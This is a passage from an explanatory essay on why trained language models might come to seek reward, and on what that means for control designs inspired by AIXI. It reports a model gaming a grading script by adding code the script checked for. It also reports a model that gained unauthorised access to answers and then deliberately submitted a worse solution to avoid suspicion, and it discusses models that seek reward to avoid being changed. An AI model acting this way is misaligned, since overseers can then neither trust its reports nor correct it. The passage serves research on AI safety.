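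A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update makes the strategies it rewards 1% more common relative to those it doesn't reward. Reasoning about the grader works in every environment. Each environment also has a habit that works only there and starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. If all the updates come from one environment, its habit and reasoning about the grader grow equally, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common. If developers spread the updates evenly over ten environments, each habit is rewarded 100 times and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reasoning about the grader is rewarded all 1,000 times and grows by a factor of about 21,000, which makes it almost eight times as common as any of the habits.

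But doing what the user meant is also a strategy that works across environments. Suppose the grader rewards it in 950 of 1,000 updates, and rewards reasoning about the grader in all 1,000. Reasoning about the grader then gains on doing what the user meant in only 50 updates, by a total factor of about 1.6. If doing what the user meant started out twice as common, it would still be more common at the end. Variety in training explains why a general strategy would replace local habits, but which general strategy becomes most common depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader is wrong.

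Direct tests of this kind of theory have so far been modest. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If traits can't change except through selection, the average level of a trait *z* changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where *w* measures how strongly training favours each response. Suppose half of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader, and that *w* averages 0.8 for these and 0.6 for the rest. The covariance is 0.05 and the average of *w* is 0.7, so the share rises by about 7 points, to 57%. The equation accurately tracked features inside a language model during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Nobody needed to know what those features meant, so the experiment supports the bookkeeping and says nothing about reward-seeking in particular.

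### From pleasing a grader to planning like AIXI

A model that breaks a promise because it predicts that the grader prefers this is still far from AIXI. AIXI would compare keeping and breaking the promise with every other plan, including taking over the grader. The promise experiment gave the model a choice between two actions within one task and measured which it took.

A reward-seeking model is also usually thought to have a much shorter horizon. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. If an episode is one coding task, the model gains nothing from a month-long plan to control its grader. Longer episodes would weaken this protection.

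AIXI maximises reward in every situation and for no further purpose, but a trained model may seek reward only as a means to another goal, or only in some contexts. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The second kind of model has no reason to please graders once they lose their power over it. A model might also try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training.

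Some observed behaviour comes closer to the argument for tampering, in which an agent investigates where its reward comes from. Højmark and colleagues describe an o3 model that found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. They also cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model took the risk of detection into account, as Cohen argues a capable agent would. But these are single cases, and they don't show a model giving up reward now to gain lasting control of it later.

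Wyeth expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. Guarantees that depend on getting human values exactly right would probably not hold for systems that only approximate AIXI, so Wyeth hopes to transfer cruder ones that help people control and correct a system. AIXI Labs plans to adapt cautious designs, such as those that defer to a mentor. The evidence on reward-seeking complicates this plan, because the Golden Handcuffs agent is cautious as a result of acting on its beliefs about very low rewards. A model that ignored its beliefs about reward would not become cautious in this way, and one that sought reward only to protect another goal might drop its caution once the reward no longer mattered to that goal. For this reason, Wyeth lists a system that reliably pursues an explicit reward among the things safety researchers might hope for from future training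 methods, although Cohen warns about this kind of system when it has no further safeguards.
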